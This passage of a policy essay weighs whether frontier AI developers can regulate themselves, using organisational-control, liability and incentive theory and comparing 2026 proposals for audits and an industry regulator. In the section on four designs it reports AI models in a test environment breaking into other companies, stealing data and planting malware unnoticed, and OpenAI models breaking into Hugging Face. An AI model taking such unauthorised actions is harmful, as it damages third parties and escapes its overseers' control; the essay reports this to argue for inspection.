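Something else would then have to keep developers careful. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, studied a similar problem inside companies, where managers sometimes have to direct people whose work they cannot evaluate. He argued that how managers should control such work depends on whether they can measure its results and whether they understand how the work produces them.

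Managers of a tin can factory understand the process perfectly, so if the workers and machines follow the right steps, the cans will be good and nobody has to inspect them. The owner of a fashion boutique can't write down the steps that make a good buyer, but can see how well each buyer's dresses sell. Managers of a company's research laboratory don't know which steps lead to a breakthrough, and it may take ten, twenty or even fifty years for anyone to appreciate a discovery.

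Ouchi says that laboratories of this kind rely on what he calls "clan" control. They recruit a few people whose long training has taught them the right values, and reinforce those values through rituals such as professional meetings, journal publication and tough questioning in seminars. Hospitals do something similar, because it is hard to measure how much each doctor or nurse contributes to a patient's recovery. Medical training therefore tries to instil integrity as well as skill.

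Ouchi also gives reasons why closer supervision could make things worse. A control system based on unreliable measurement tends to reward a narrow range of unhelpful behaviour. Explicit monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, so they comply without enthusiasm and then need more monitoring. He suggests that organisations in fast-growing technologies may be better suited to clan control than to rules or markets.

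A frontier developer looks a lot like the research laboratory. Nobody can list the steps that would guarantee a safe model, and the result that matters most may appear years later or never. On this view, the best protection is a staff who would be horrified to contribute to a catastrophe, and who have the time and standing to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Under a detailed legal duty, they might learn to satisfy the regulator rather than look for those dangers. This application of Ouchi's argument is a reconstruction, because he wrote about how employers control employees, not how a government should treat firms.

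Frontier developers may also not meet the theory's conditions for clan control. It needs stable membership, since people acquire values more slowly than skills. Growth, turnover and specialisation weaken it, and frontier developers have grown fast and often hire from one another. Ouchi adds that a clan corrects itself slowly and can drift far off course before anyone notices. He considers clans appealing but able to survive only in unusual conditions, whereas bureaucracy is less appealing but survives almost anywhere.

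The most important condition is that people's goals hardly conflict. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, finds clans efficient when performance is hard to judge and goals are close together. If performance is hard to judge and goals conflict, the parties can neither trust each other nor check each other's work, and none of his mechanisms fits well. A laboratory's scientists may share all their employer's goals, but those goals may not be the public's. For example, staff who were all devoted to building the most powerful model first would form a very strong clan. Professional standards like medicine's would protect the public better than loyalty to one company, although medicine also has outside bodies that certify its members.

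Ouchi's fourth example, the Apollo programme, poses a problem for defenders of self-regulation. The programme could measure its result, since a crew either got to the moon and back or did not, and it could also specify every step of the journey. Ouchi says it had hundreds of controllers monitor every step because a single failure would have been prohibitively expensive. Nobody knows how to specify every step of building a safe frontier model, as a defender can reply, but people can specify some of them, such as who has access to the weights, which tests must come before a release, and who has the authority to stop one. Outsiders can check whether a developer took those steps even if they don't know how likely a catastrophe is.

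### From flexible regulation to no regulation

Even if these points about measurement and expertise are right, they don't show that government should leave developers alone. Coglianese and Lazer's table compares three kinds of regulation and omits the option of having none. They say that choosing among the three presumes a need for government to regulate. Costly measurement and varied firms can therefore favour one kind of rule over another without being a reason to have no rule.

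The model of penalties includes the option of no rule, but only scenario A supports it. In the other three scenarios, Coglianese and Lazer say, management-based regulation works only if the government can monitor planning, implementation or both. They think scenario D, in which the government has to enforce both, is likely the most common. Even in scenario A, they warn, some firms may adopt a voluntary programme as a public-relations ploy.

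Which scenario a firm is in depends on its own gains and losses, and an unobservable outcome does not move it into scenario A. If anything, it moves the firm further away. Food plants are in scenario D because contamination is hard to trace, which means that a careless plant may never face consequences for the harm it causes. Hidden outcomes can therefore weaken a firm's incentive to be careful, as well as making officials' rules clumsy.

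Coglianese and Crum do not recommend leaving AI firms alone either. They write that even requiring good management is not enough, because without continuing oversight some organisations will just go through the motions. They want some form of auditing, and they think a general-purpose model needs a leash suited to the range of harm it could do. For systems with a known history of problems, they suggest more frequent monitoring, or even requiring a regulator to approve the firm's plan. Coglianese worries in his essay that firms might take such duties seriously at first and later treat them as routine paperwork. That is a reason to doubt management-based regulation, but a self-regulating firm could lose its rigour in the same way.

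They also distinguish three ways an AI system can go wrong, which they compare to a dog its owner trained to bite, a dog its owner trained badly, and a dog that refuses to obey. Developers' superior knowledge is a good reason to rely on them in the second and third cases, where the firm wants a safe system and has to work out how to get one, but not in the first, where the firm's own goals are the problem.

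Even a sceptic about regulating AI development may still want much more than self-regulation. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that compulsory safety tests before release would work, because the risks are too broad, the uses too flexible and the technology too fast. But he would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, red-team findings, safety evaluations and incidents. A designated government body could read the records in confidence and require a developer to reduce a risk before it became a crisis. Koonin warns that such requirements can turn into "compliance theater", but still prefers them to none. American federal policy is closer to self-regulation than his proposal is. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to share models with government evaluators, and includes a provision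 that the order must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

Koonin supplies one more argument that a defender of self-regulation could use. Banks need charters and access to the central bank, so supervisors have leverage over them, but an AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or release its model openly. In the model, the government might be unable to make P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> large enough to matter, leaving only voluntary restraint. But this argument depends on the government being weak, and it would apply just as well if everyone could measure the risk perfectly.

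### Developers' own stake in avoiding a catastrophe

The defender's best reply is that frontier AI is in scenario A, because a catastrophe would also be disastrous for the developer. Coglianese and Lazer note that a food company known for making people ill will not stay in business very long. A developer that caused mass casualties would probably fare worse. It could lose its customers, its freedom to operate and most of its value, and its managers and their families might be among the victims.

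This stake could be large enough to justify a lot of spending on safety. If a developer worth $500 billion would lose everything in a catastrophe, a safeguard that cut its annual risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save it an expected $500 million a year. The developer would have a purely selfish reason to adopt any such safeguard that cost less than that. This incentive would not require a regulator to measure the risk, and it would not depend much on the chance of a fine or the difficulty of proving who caused the harm. The calculation assumes that the managers have a fair idea of the risk and care about the company's long-run value, and it leaves out losses that fall on everyone else.

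Developers' behaviour gives the reply some support. They began writing safety frameworks before any law required them to, as the model predicts they would if planning is in their interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in current use. Developers may have written them partly to impress the public or head off legislation, but they did at least some planning without being legally required to. Voluntary planning will be harder to infer now that California requires frameworks and, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, developers that sign the EU's code of practice must supply them to the AI Office.

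But voluntary planning fits scenario C as well as scenario A. In both, a developer studies the risk and writes a framework because it expects to benefit. The difference appears only when following the plan becomes expensive, for instance when a test result means the developer should delay a release while a competitor goes ahead. The frameworks alone don't show which scenario applies. The *International AI Safety Report* states that their practical effect depends on how well developers implement them, and that outside assessments of compliance are still limited because there is little public information and no standard external audit. Without such checks, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer had followed its framework at great expense or quietly decided not to.

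## The case that unobservable outcomes defeat self-regulation

A developer has a large stake in avoiding a catastrophe, but the public's stake is larger. If a catastrophe cost the world $10 trillion and the developer responsible was worth $1 trillion, at least nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people. Outsiders cannot see how well the developer performs, so they cannot narrow this gap with rewards and punishments. Sceptics therefore expect a self-regulating developer to spend too little on safety, even if its managers are competent and mean no harm.

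### What visible performance does for self-regulation

Self-regulation has serious defenders. In *Industry Self-Regulation*, Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue that regulatory theorists dismissed it too early and that economists overlooked it because they study individual firms rather than groups. They think an industry can develop its own morality, but they also examine outside pressure and the roles of the state and third parties, so they do not rely on that morality alone. Gunningham and Sinclair are more cautious in *Designing Smart Regulation*, writing that self-regulation is unreliable when used alone and that its success depends heavily on how far private interests diverge from the public interest.

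Customers, lenders and insurers can bring the two interests closer together if they can see evidence of how a company behaves. Grabosky (2017), in *Meta-regulation*, gives the example of a supermarket buyer who asks to see the pesticide records of a winery's grape growers. If the buyer dislikes what the growers sprayed, or how soon before the harvest they sprayed it, the supermarket goes to another winery. Banks may refuse to lend to a company with a poor safety record, and insurers may refuse to cover it.

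Customers can find out within days whether a model writes good code. But by using it they learn almost nothing about its chance of contributing to a pandemic, and the developer's clean record adds little. They will therefore pay for better code but have no good way to pay for lower risk. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers anyway.

An industry can try to solve this problem by setting up a scheme that vouches for its members. Tasman Asia Pacific's *Analysis of market circumstances*, a report for an Australian government taskforce, explains why accountants did so. Clients struggle to tell good accountants from bad ones, so one accountant's poor work damages the whole profession. But firms with something to hide also have a reason to join such a scheme, because membership makes them look respectable. The report recommends vetting applicants, monitoring members and punishing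 those who break the rules, all of which require somebody to observe what members do. It also lists ways for a scheme's managers to find out about harm, such as complaints and customer surveys, but these would reveal little about a catastrophe that has not happened.

Developers could discipline one another instead. Suppose several agree to delay each new model until it passes safety tests. Each would gain by cheating while the others kept their word. The agreement can last only if that gain is smaller than the penalty the others can impose multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Developers can immediately see a rival's prices and release dates, but not whether it tested a model thoroughly or what it is running in-house. A developer that merely suspects its rivals of cheating may cheat too.

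Andrew King, who studies industry self-regulation at the Tuck School of Business, lists a direct way to punish violators as the first condition for its success, followed by clear and impartial checks on compliance. But he notes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that an association that punishes its members may break antitrust law. One of his success stories is a fishery at Port Lincoln, Australia, where fishermen cut their own catch limits and ended up earning more. It helped that anyone can weigh a catch, and that fishermen soon find more lobsters in their pots when the stock recovers.

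The fishermen could also learn whether their rules worked, which matters even when nobody wants to cheat. Suppose 5% of a hospital's surgical patients develop an infection, and a new cleaning routine would halve that rate. Testing the old and new routines on about 900 patients each would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Now suppose a safeguard would halve a developer's risk of catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The same test would need about 4,700 developer-years with the safeguard and another 4,700 without it.

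A developer that drops a vital safeguard will usually see no consequences, just as if the safeguard had been useless. Managers who regularly look for savings can therefore keep removing protections for years without any sign that they have gone too far.

The Australian taskforce reached a similar conclusion without considering AI. According to the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, it found that self-regulation works best when the problem is clearly defined and there is no high risk of serious or widespread harm. A government checklist the taskforce cited reserved self-regulation for cases where a failure would have small consequences and the market could fix the problem itself. Frontier AI meets some of the taskforce's other conditions, such as having large firms with the money to run a scheme, but an industry association would still have to know which of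 its members are careless.

### The incentive to keep a safeguard

The argument about incentives can be stated as a condition. A firm that cares only about money will keep a safeguard if

C < q × L,

where C is the cost of the safeguard, q is the chance that the firm gets caught without it, and L is what the firm then loses. A firm can get caught by an accident, an inspector, a journalist or an employee who talks. If there are several ways, the firm adds up q × L for each of them.

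A hypothetical safeguard costs a developer $3 billion a year. Skipping it adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in harm. Society should want the developer to keep the safeguard, because skipping it adds $10 billion a year to the expected harm. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so skipping the safeguard adds at most $1 billion a year to its own expected loss. The developer is therefore at least $2 billion a year better off, on average, without the safeguard.

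The developer's managers may skip the safeguard even if they estimate the risk correctly and care about the company's value over decades. They would choose differently if an auditor had a 50% chance each year of discovering that the safeguard was missing, and the penalty were $8 billion.

| | Annual cost of keeping the safeguard | Expected annual cost of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $3 billion | $10 billion |
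| Developer, no audit | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer, with audit | $3 billion | $5 billion |

The audit adds $4 billion to the expected cost of skipping the safeguard, which alone outweighs the saving. The auditor has to know that the safeguard is worth having and be able to tell whether the developer has it, without having to measure the risk of catastrophe or wait for one to happen.

A penalty half as large, or a 25% chance of detection, would leave the developer indifferent between keeping and skipping the safeguard. The penalty and the chance of detection are not equally easy to change, though. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about 100 sources for the British government, found that monitoring a firm may improve results more than threatening it with regulation.

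By this arithmetic, California's fines would make almost no difference to the developer's choice. The EU's maximum fine would be $3 billion for a developer with $100 billion in revenue, which would be enough to change that choice if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. Losing access to the European market might be a stronger threat.

The example favors self-regulation by assuming that a catastrophe would always cost the developer everything. If investigators had only a 50% chance of tracing a pandemic back to the model, the developer's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Tracing would matter less if the catastrophe were so large that it ruined the developer along with everyone else.

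If the safeguard cost $800 million, however, the developer would buy it without any audit. Evidence that developers spend heavily on safety therefore doesn't refute the sceptics, who predict that developers will forgo safeguards that are worth their cost to the public but not to the developer. In this example, these include every safeguard that costs between $1 billion and $10 billion a year and would cut the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points.

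### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court's award "judgment proof". Even a trillion-dollar company is judgment proof if it can cause $10 trillion in harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects a firm's behaviour. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company treats any liability above $100 million as though it were $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it should not build, and spend too little on making it safe.

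In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm H, the best x for society is the one that minimises x + p(x)H. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets of only A, will instead minimise x + p(x)A. It will stop spending when another dollar of care saves it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save society ten.

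How much difference this makes depends on how quickly spending on care reduces the risk. Suppose each additional $1 billion a year halves the remaining risk. With $10 trillion at stake, the spending is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 0.014% a year. A developer with $1 trillion in assets would stop at about 0.14%, ten times as high, and spend $3.3 billion a year less.

Shavell found that a firm has a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule, which makes it liable only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the total risk is 0.4% a year without a $3 billion safeguard and 0.3% with it. If the developer is liable regardless of its precautions, the safeguard reduces its expected liability from $4 billion to $3 billion, a saving of $1 billion that doesn't cover the safeguard's price. If a court would excuse a developer that had the safeguard, its expected liability falls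 from $4 billion to zero, so the safeguard is worth buying.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have some force in American negligence law. Judges ask what practice would have been reasonable, and can find a firm negligent even if its whole industry does the same thing. In 1932, for example, a court blamed a tugboat owner for not fitting a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. Self-regulation could help the courts by producing a published standard for AI safety, which a court could use to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

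But the negligence rule helps only if the developer expects a court to survive the catastrophe, trace the cause and identify the missing safeguard. It also doesn't cover the risk that remains when the developer has taken proper care. In the example, a 0.3% annual chance of $10 trillion in harm costs the public an expected $30 billion a year. The developer pays none of this, so it might go ahead with a model whose benefits are worth less than the expected harm.

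Insurance could in principle solve this problem, since an insurer that had to pay for the whole loss would charge for the whole risk. But a firm that cannot pay for the harm has little reason to buy full cover. At a fair price, insuring against the extra 0.1% risk would cost $10 billion a year, and $9 billion of that would pay for losses the developer would never bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful each firm is. If insurers can't, firms take no care, because they pay the same premium whatever they do. Insurers of frontier AI would have the same uninformative accident record as everybody else, so they would need to inspect the developers, and even then no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

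Shavell considers other remedies, including criminal penalties for those responsible and direct regulation of safety, but all have drawbacks. He notes that regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he listed four factors that should decide between regulating a risk and leaving it to lawsuits: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers know their own models, which is a reason to leave the methods to them. But they could not pay for a catastrophe and might avoid blame for one, which are reasons to regulate.

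### Effort goes to what others can measure

The calculations so far treat safety as something that a developer either buys or does not buy. In practice, a developer's staff must divide limited time between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a theory of how people respond to this problem, which explains why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and its workers would respond strongly to bonuses.

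Their best-known example is teaching. A school can measure test scores fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers for test scores, they will work harder on test scores and may spend less time on everything else. In the simplest version of the theory, an hour on either task is equally tiring, so a teacher who earns more from an hour of test preparation will put no paid effort into curiosity. A school that values both may do better to pay a fixed salary and rely on teachers to divide their time sensibly.

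Managers at a frontier developer can count revenue and users, and compare their models' scores with those of rivals within days of a release. Nobody can produce a similar figure for the reduction in the risk of catastrophe. If two projects need the same engineers and only one will show up in next quarter's results, managers will find it easier to defend staffing that one, even if nobody at the company opposes safety.

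The same thing can happen within safety work. A developer can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests on a standard test, and publish a better score with each release. It is harder to measure whether an employee would report a frightening result to the board, or whether the model would behave differently in a situation no one thought to test. If customers and officials look only at the refusal rate, the developer has a reason to neglect what the test doesn't measure.

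Defenders of self-regulation can use this theory to support Ouchi's warning about unreliable measurement. Large fines tied to test scores may do more harm than good, and officials might do better to leave developers alone, as a school might pay its teachers a fixed salary. But developers are not on a fixed salary, because the market already pays them handsomely for capable models. Leaving them alone would keep this strong incentive to improve capability, which is measurable, without adding any incentive to improve safety.

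Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider giving the tasks to different people, so that those whose work is hard to measure have no bonus to distract them. A developer could do this with a safety team whose pay and promotion do not depend on releases. That would protect the team's time, but the executives who set its budget and decide whether to act on its advice would still answer to investors.

### Procedures that do not lead to safety

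A developer may be unsafe even if it does everything it promised. Sociologists have studied this problem in other organisations since John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that organisations often adopt plans, departments and evaluation procedures because society expects respectable organisations to have them. Managers may then keep these separate from the daily work so that they don't interfere with it. A company might, for example, set up a safety committee and never consult it.

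Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. In a means-ends gap, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. An auditor who compares the organisation's conduct with its written rules will find nothing wrong.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, examines when this second gap is likely in voluntary standards for environmental and social problems, such as those used to certify coffee or timber. He finds it mainly in "highly opaque fields", where people struggle to understand what firms do, what causes what, and how well anyone is performing. All three difficulties apply to catastrophic risk from AI.

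Wijen's main conclusion is that making firms comply with a standard can conflict with achieving the standard's goal. To ensure that firms keep their promises, the people who run a standard need clear, uniform rules and strong incentives to follow them. But uniform rules are poorly suited to complicated, changing problems, so strict compliance can take firms further from the goal. Looser rules let firms adapt to their circumstances, but also let them do less. Wijen thinks that standards in very opaque fields cannot fully achieve their goals, though they can get closer if firms come to share the goals and if separate rules cover particular niches. *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, a later study, supports part of this by finding that rigid standards are effective for issues that are easy to understand.

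A framework might require a developer to test each model for help with biological weapons, using 500 set questions, and to strengthen its safeguards if the model answers more than 60% correctly. The developer could run the test every time, report the score honestly and stay below the limit. Its models might still be dangerous, because the questions cover textbook knowledge and an attacker would need help with practical laboratory work. With ordinary accidents, injuries would eventually show that the test was measuring the wrong thing. Without that evidence, the developer could pass the test for years and become more confident each time.

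The nuclear industry has had a similar problem, though it has much more experience of rare disasters. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that, before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japanese nuclear officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety.

This is also a problem for supervised self-management. The auditor in the earlier example could correct the developer's incentives because everybody knew that the safeguard worked. If nobody knows which safeguards work, an $8 billion penalty may only make developers follow the wrong procedure carefully. A legal duty would still stop a developer from dropping a safeguard that experts had good reason to value, and an outsider might notice a weakness that the developer had missed, but neither would replace the missing feedback on which safeguards work.

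Evidence from other industries is also discouraging. Bowen (2019) reports mounting evidence that industry-led schemes too often fail to fix the problems they exist to solve. That evidence mostly concerns measurable harms, such as pollution, which should be easier for an industry to regulate than harms nobody can observe.

### Shared ruin

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a catastrophe would ruin the whole industry, so developers have a reason to police one another. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports King's evidence that such fears are realistic. When one chemical company had an accident, the share prices of companies with related operations fell in the following days.

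Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy them all. If one developer skips the $3 billion safeguard, the industry loses an expected $5 billion a year. That developer still makes a net gain of $2 billion, but its four rivals lose $4 billion between them. The rivals would gain by forcing it to keep the safeguard, or even by paying it to.

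The conditions for this look fairly good in frontier AI. McEntaggart and colleagues found that peer pressure is most likely to bring firms into a scheme when the industry is small and its firms are similar and closely connected. Rivals also understand one another's work better than the public does. The threat of shared ruin therefore makes self-regulation depend less on what customers and voters can see, since only the other developers have to see it.

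However, developers have to be able to see when one of them cheats, and they need some way to punish it. Companies that guard their research from rivals might not want those rivals as inspectors. Even the American nuclear industry's much-admired scheme turned to the federal regulator to deal with its worst laggard. Five developers acting together would also refuse a safeguard that cost each of them $7 billion, because they would be protecting $5 trillion while the public has $10 trillion at stake. The prospect of shared ruin can also make a developer less careful, because if it expects a rival to cause a catastrophe within a few years, it has less of a future to protect.

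### Staff who care about safety

The incentive condition assumes that people care only about money, which is false of most people. In the example, skipping the safeguard costs the developer $1 billion a year in expected losses and everybody else $9 billion. Managers would keep the safeguard if they gave other people's losses at least 22% as much weight as the company's own. Many managers might do so, particularly when the losses are deaths.

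Some evidence suggests that firms can be sincere about policing themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to self-regulation. According to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, law professor Jodi Short found that companies that made this commitment complied better afterwards, but only under certain conditions. The agency could also penalise these companies, so the finding is weak evidence of what they would have done on their own.

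Competition also makes it harder for managers to act on conscience. A developer that spends $3 billion a year more on safety than its rivals has less money for research and computing power, and investors may replace managers who accept this for long. It helps if customers will pay extra for safety, but they first have to know which developer is safer.

More fundamentally, even conscientious managers can act only on what they believe about the risk. Suppose they care about strangers as much as about their own company, but think that skipping the safeguard adds only 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk, a tenth of the true figure. They would estimate the expected harm at $1 billion a year and decide in good faith that a $3 billion safeguard was not worth the cost. Customers would tell a developer if it was wrong about the quality of its code, but it can stay wrong about the risk of catastrophe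 indefinitely. People who think the risk is small are also probably more willing to build frontier models.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for that harm and also, before any catastrophe happened, for having risked one too large for any court to make it pay for afterward.

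Suppose that a developer without the $3 billion safeguard has a 10% chance each year of causing a minor incident of this kind, and that the safeguard eliminates this risk. Damages of $20 billion per incident would add $2 billion a year to the expected cost of skipping the safeguard, just enough to make the developer indifferent. Damages of $90 billion would raise the added cost to $9 billion a year, the full amount that the developer currently imposes on others. A company worth $1 trillion could pay either amount, so the proposal avoids the problem that Shavell identified. It also leaves the developer free to choose its own safeguards.

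Courts would find it hard to set the amount. To arrive at $90 billion, a judge or jury would have to know how likely the incident was and how likely the same weakness was to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can measure the second probability. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If an incident did $100 million in harm, that ruling would limit the punitive award to about $900 million unless the courts made an exception. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal their near misses or avoid investigating them.

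If these problems have solutions, Weil's proposal would refute the claim that developers are accountable to no one for rare catastrophes. Because it would create a legal liability, the proposal supports giving developers freedom over their methods more than it supports self-regulation. It also depends on dangerous weaknesses causing smaller accidents first, since a developer whose first serious failure was the catastrophe would have paid nothing beforehand.

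## The case for outside inspection, and doubts that inspection can work

The main arguments for and against self-regulation are compatible. If nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, developers should design their own safeguards, because officials would design them badly. Somebody with legal powers should then check the safeguards, because customers, insurers and voters can't. Under management-based regulation, firms choose their methods but must still act, so these conclusions seem to conflict only if one confuses it with self-regulation.

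Supervised self-management separates the two freedoms. A developer would decide, for example, how to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. An inspector would check that the developer ran the tests, ask why it chose them, read the results, and be able to punish it for hiding a bad result. The inspector could do this without knowing the probability of a pandemic.

### What an inspector needs

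The federal agency that regulates American pipelines once asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to choose between kinds of safety rule when disasters are rare. Coglianese, who served on the committee that replied, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, explained its conclusions in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). The committee sorted rules by whether they address one contributor to a risk or the whole risk, and by whether they prescribe actions or results. Management-based rules address the whole risk by requiring firms to run a system for finding and reducing hazards. Firms do not have to show that their risk of disaster has fallen, which Coglianese and Menzies think would be particularly difficult.

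The committee concluded that management-based rules can be valuable against rare and complex disasters, but only if the regulator can audit firms, inspect them in the field and motivate them to comply, and the firms can plan, assess and act. Coglianese and Menzies also admit that it is inherently difficult to judge whether rules against rare disasters are working, even after an accident. They therefore base their support for management-based rules on academic research and case studies of two industries in four countries, rather than on a count of disasters prevented.

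Frontier developers have the staff and money to do their part, but American regulators are much less well prepared. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report that outside evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. They add that the relevant expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. The obvious home for a government inspectorate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

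Inspectors also need the threat of penalties. Anthropic had agreed to admit independent evaluators, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to bank regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. If an invited evaluator reports a problem, the company can ignore the report or withdraw the invitation.

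### Four designs for American oversight

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate what inspectors might add. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records. It found that a contractor's mistake had given models in a test environment access to the internet, and that months earlier they had used it to break into three other companies. The models stole data from one and planted malware at another. Nobody detected this at the time, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public knows about these events only because the companies chose to disclose them. But Anthropic itself did not know about its incidents until it had a reason to look, and an inspector who asks for the logs gives a developer such a reason.

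Freedman and Hadfield want licensed private auditors to do this work. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress proposed on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, independent verification organisations would judge whether each developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect this to create a profession outside the companies and eventually to give insurers an assessment they can trust. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, also campaigns for audits of frontier developers. It has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide, from limited testing of the kind developers already commission to a level that could support an international treaty.

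In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) of Harvard Law School proposes that the industry police itself under government control. His model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, industry fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules. An AI version would need an exemption from antitrust law, which is one of the main obstacles to developers disciplining each other. Thomas argues that compulsory membership would also keep developers that spend more on safety from falling behind rivals that spend less.

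Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a detailed design for an industry body under a government supervisor. The body's technical staff would draft rules, which would need approval from both the supervisor and a board with a majority of independent members. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's answer was inadequate. Separate enforcement staff would audit developers, from their selection of training data to their monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them, even inside the developer's company. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. Thomas thinks good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and that an industry body could pay this but Congress would not let a government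 agency do so.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a gentler version in July 2026. Developers would fund a standards body whose board included independent experts and people from the open-source community. At first, they would voluntarily submit their models for testing about thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the body could make them a condition of distributing a model in the United States. According to Kahn, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that the plan needed a precise timetable for becoming compulsory. Kahn also cites a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. A supervised industry body can therefore fail as a weak regulator does, if the penalties companies expect are smaller than the cost of complying.

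Amodei's proposals became stricter during the year. In June he called for compulsory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains that government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and that the government could stop developers from training models as well as releasing them. This answers Karpf's objection, since the evaluators would have legal backing.

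| Design | Who writes the rules | Who gets access | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | An industry body, with government approval | The body's own examiners, including to models in internal use | The body, through tests before use; the government, by suspending a model |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body | The body's testers, at first by invitation | Nobody at first; later the tests could become a condition of US distribution |
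| Freedman and Hadfield | Developers write frameworks, under federal requirements | Licensed private auditors | They name nobody |
| Amodei | Congress, with an expert agency to apply capability thresholds | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government, including during training |

The designs differ most in who can stop a model. An inspector without that power can still inform the people who have it, but the delay may matter. One federal framework from June 2026 would have required CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but would not have let it block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could have gone ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A government could weaken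 the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

Giving one private body all of these powers also raises a constitutional problem. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Constitution limits Congress's ability to hand coercive power to private parties. The government would have to closely supervise an industry body that could keep developers out of the market, and that supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Securities regulation has already moved toward closer government supervision. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the stock exchanges to take the lead while the government held its own powers in reserve, but Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after gaps had appeared in the exchanges' performance.

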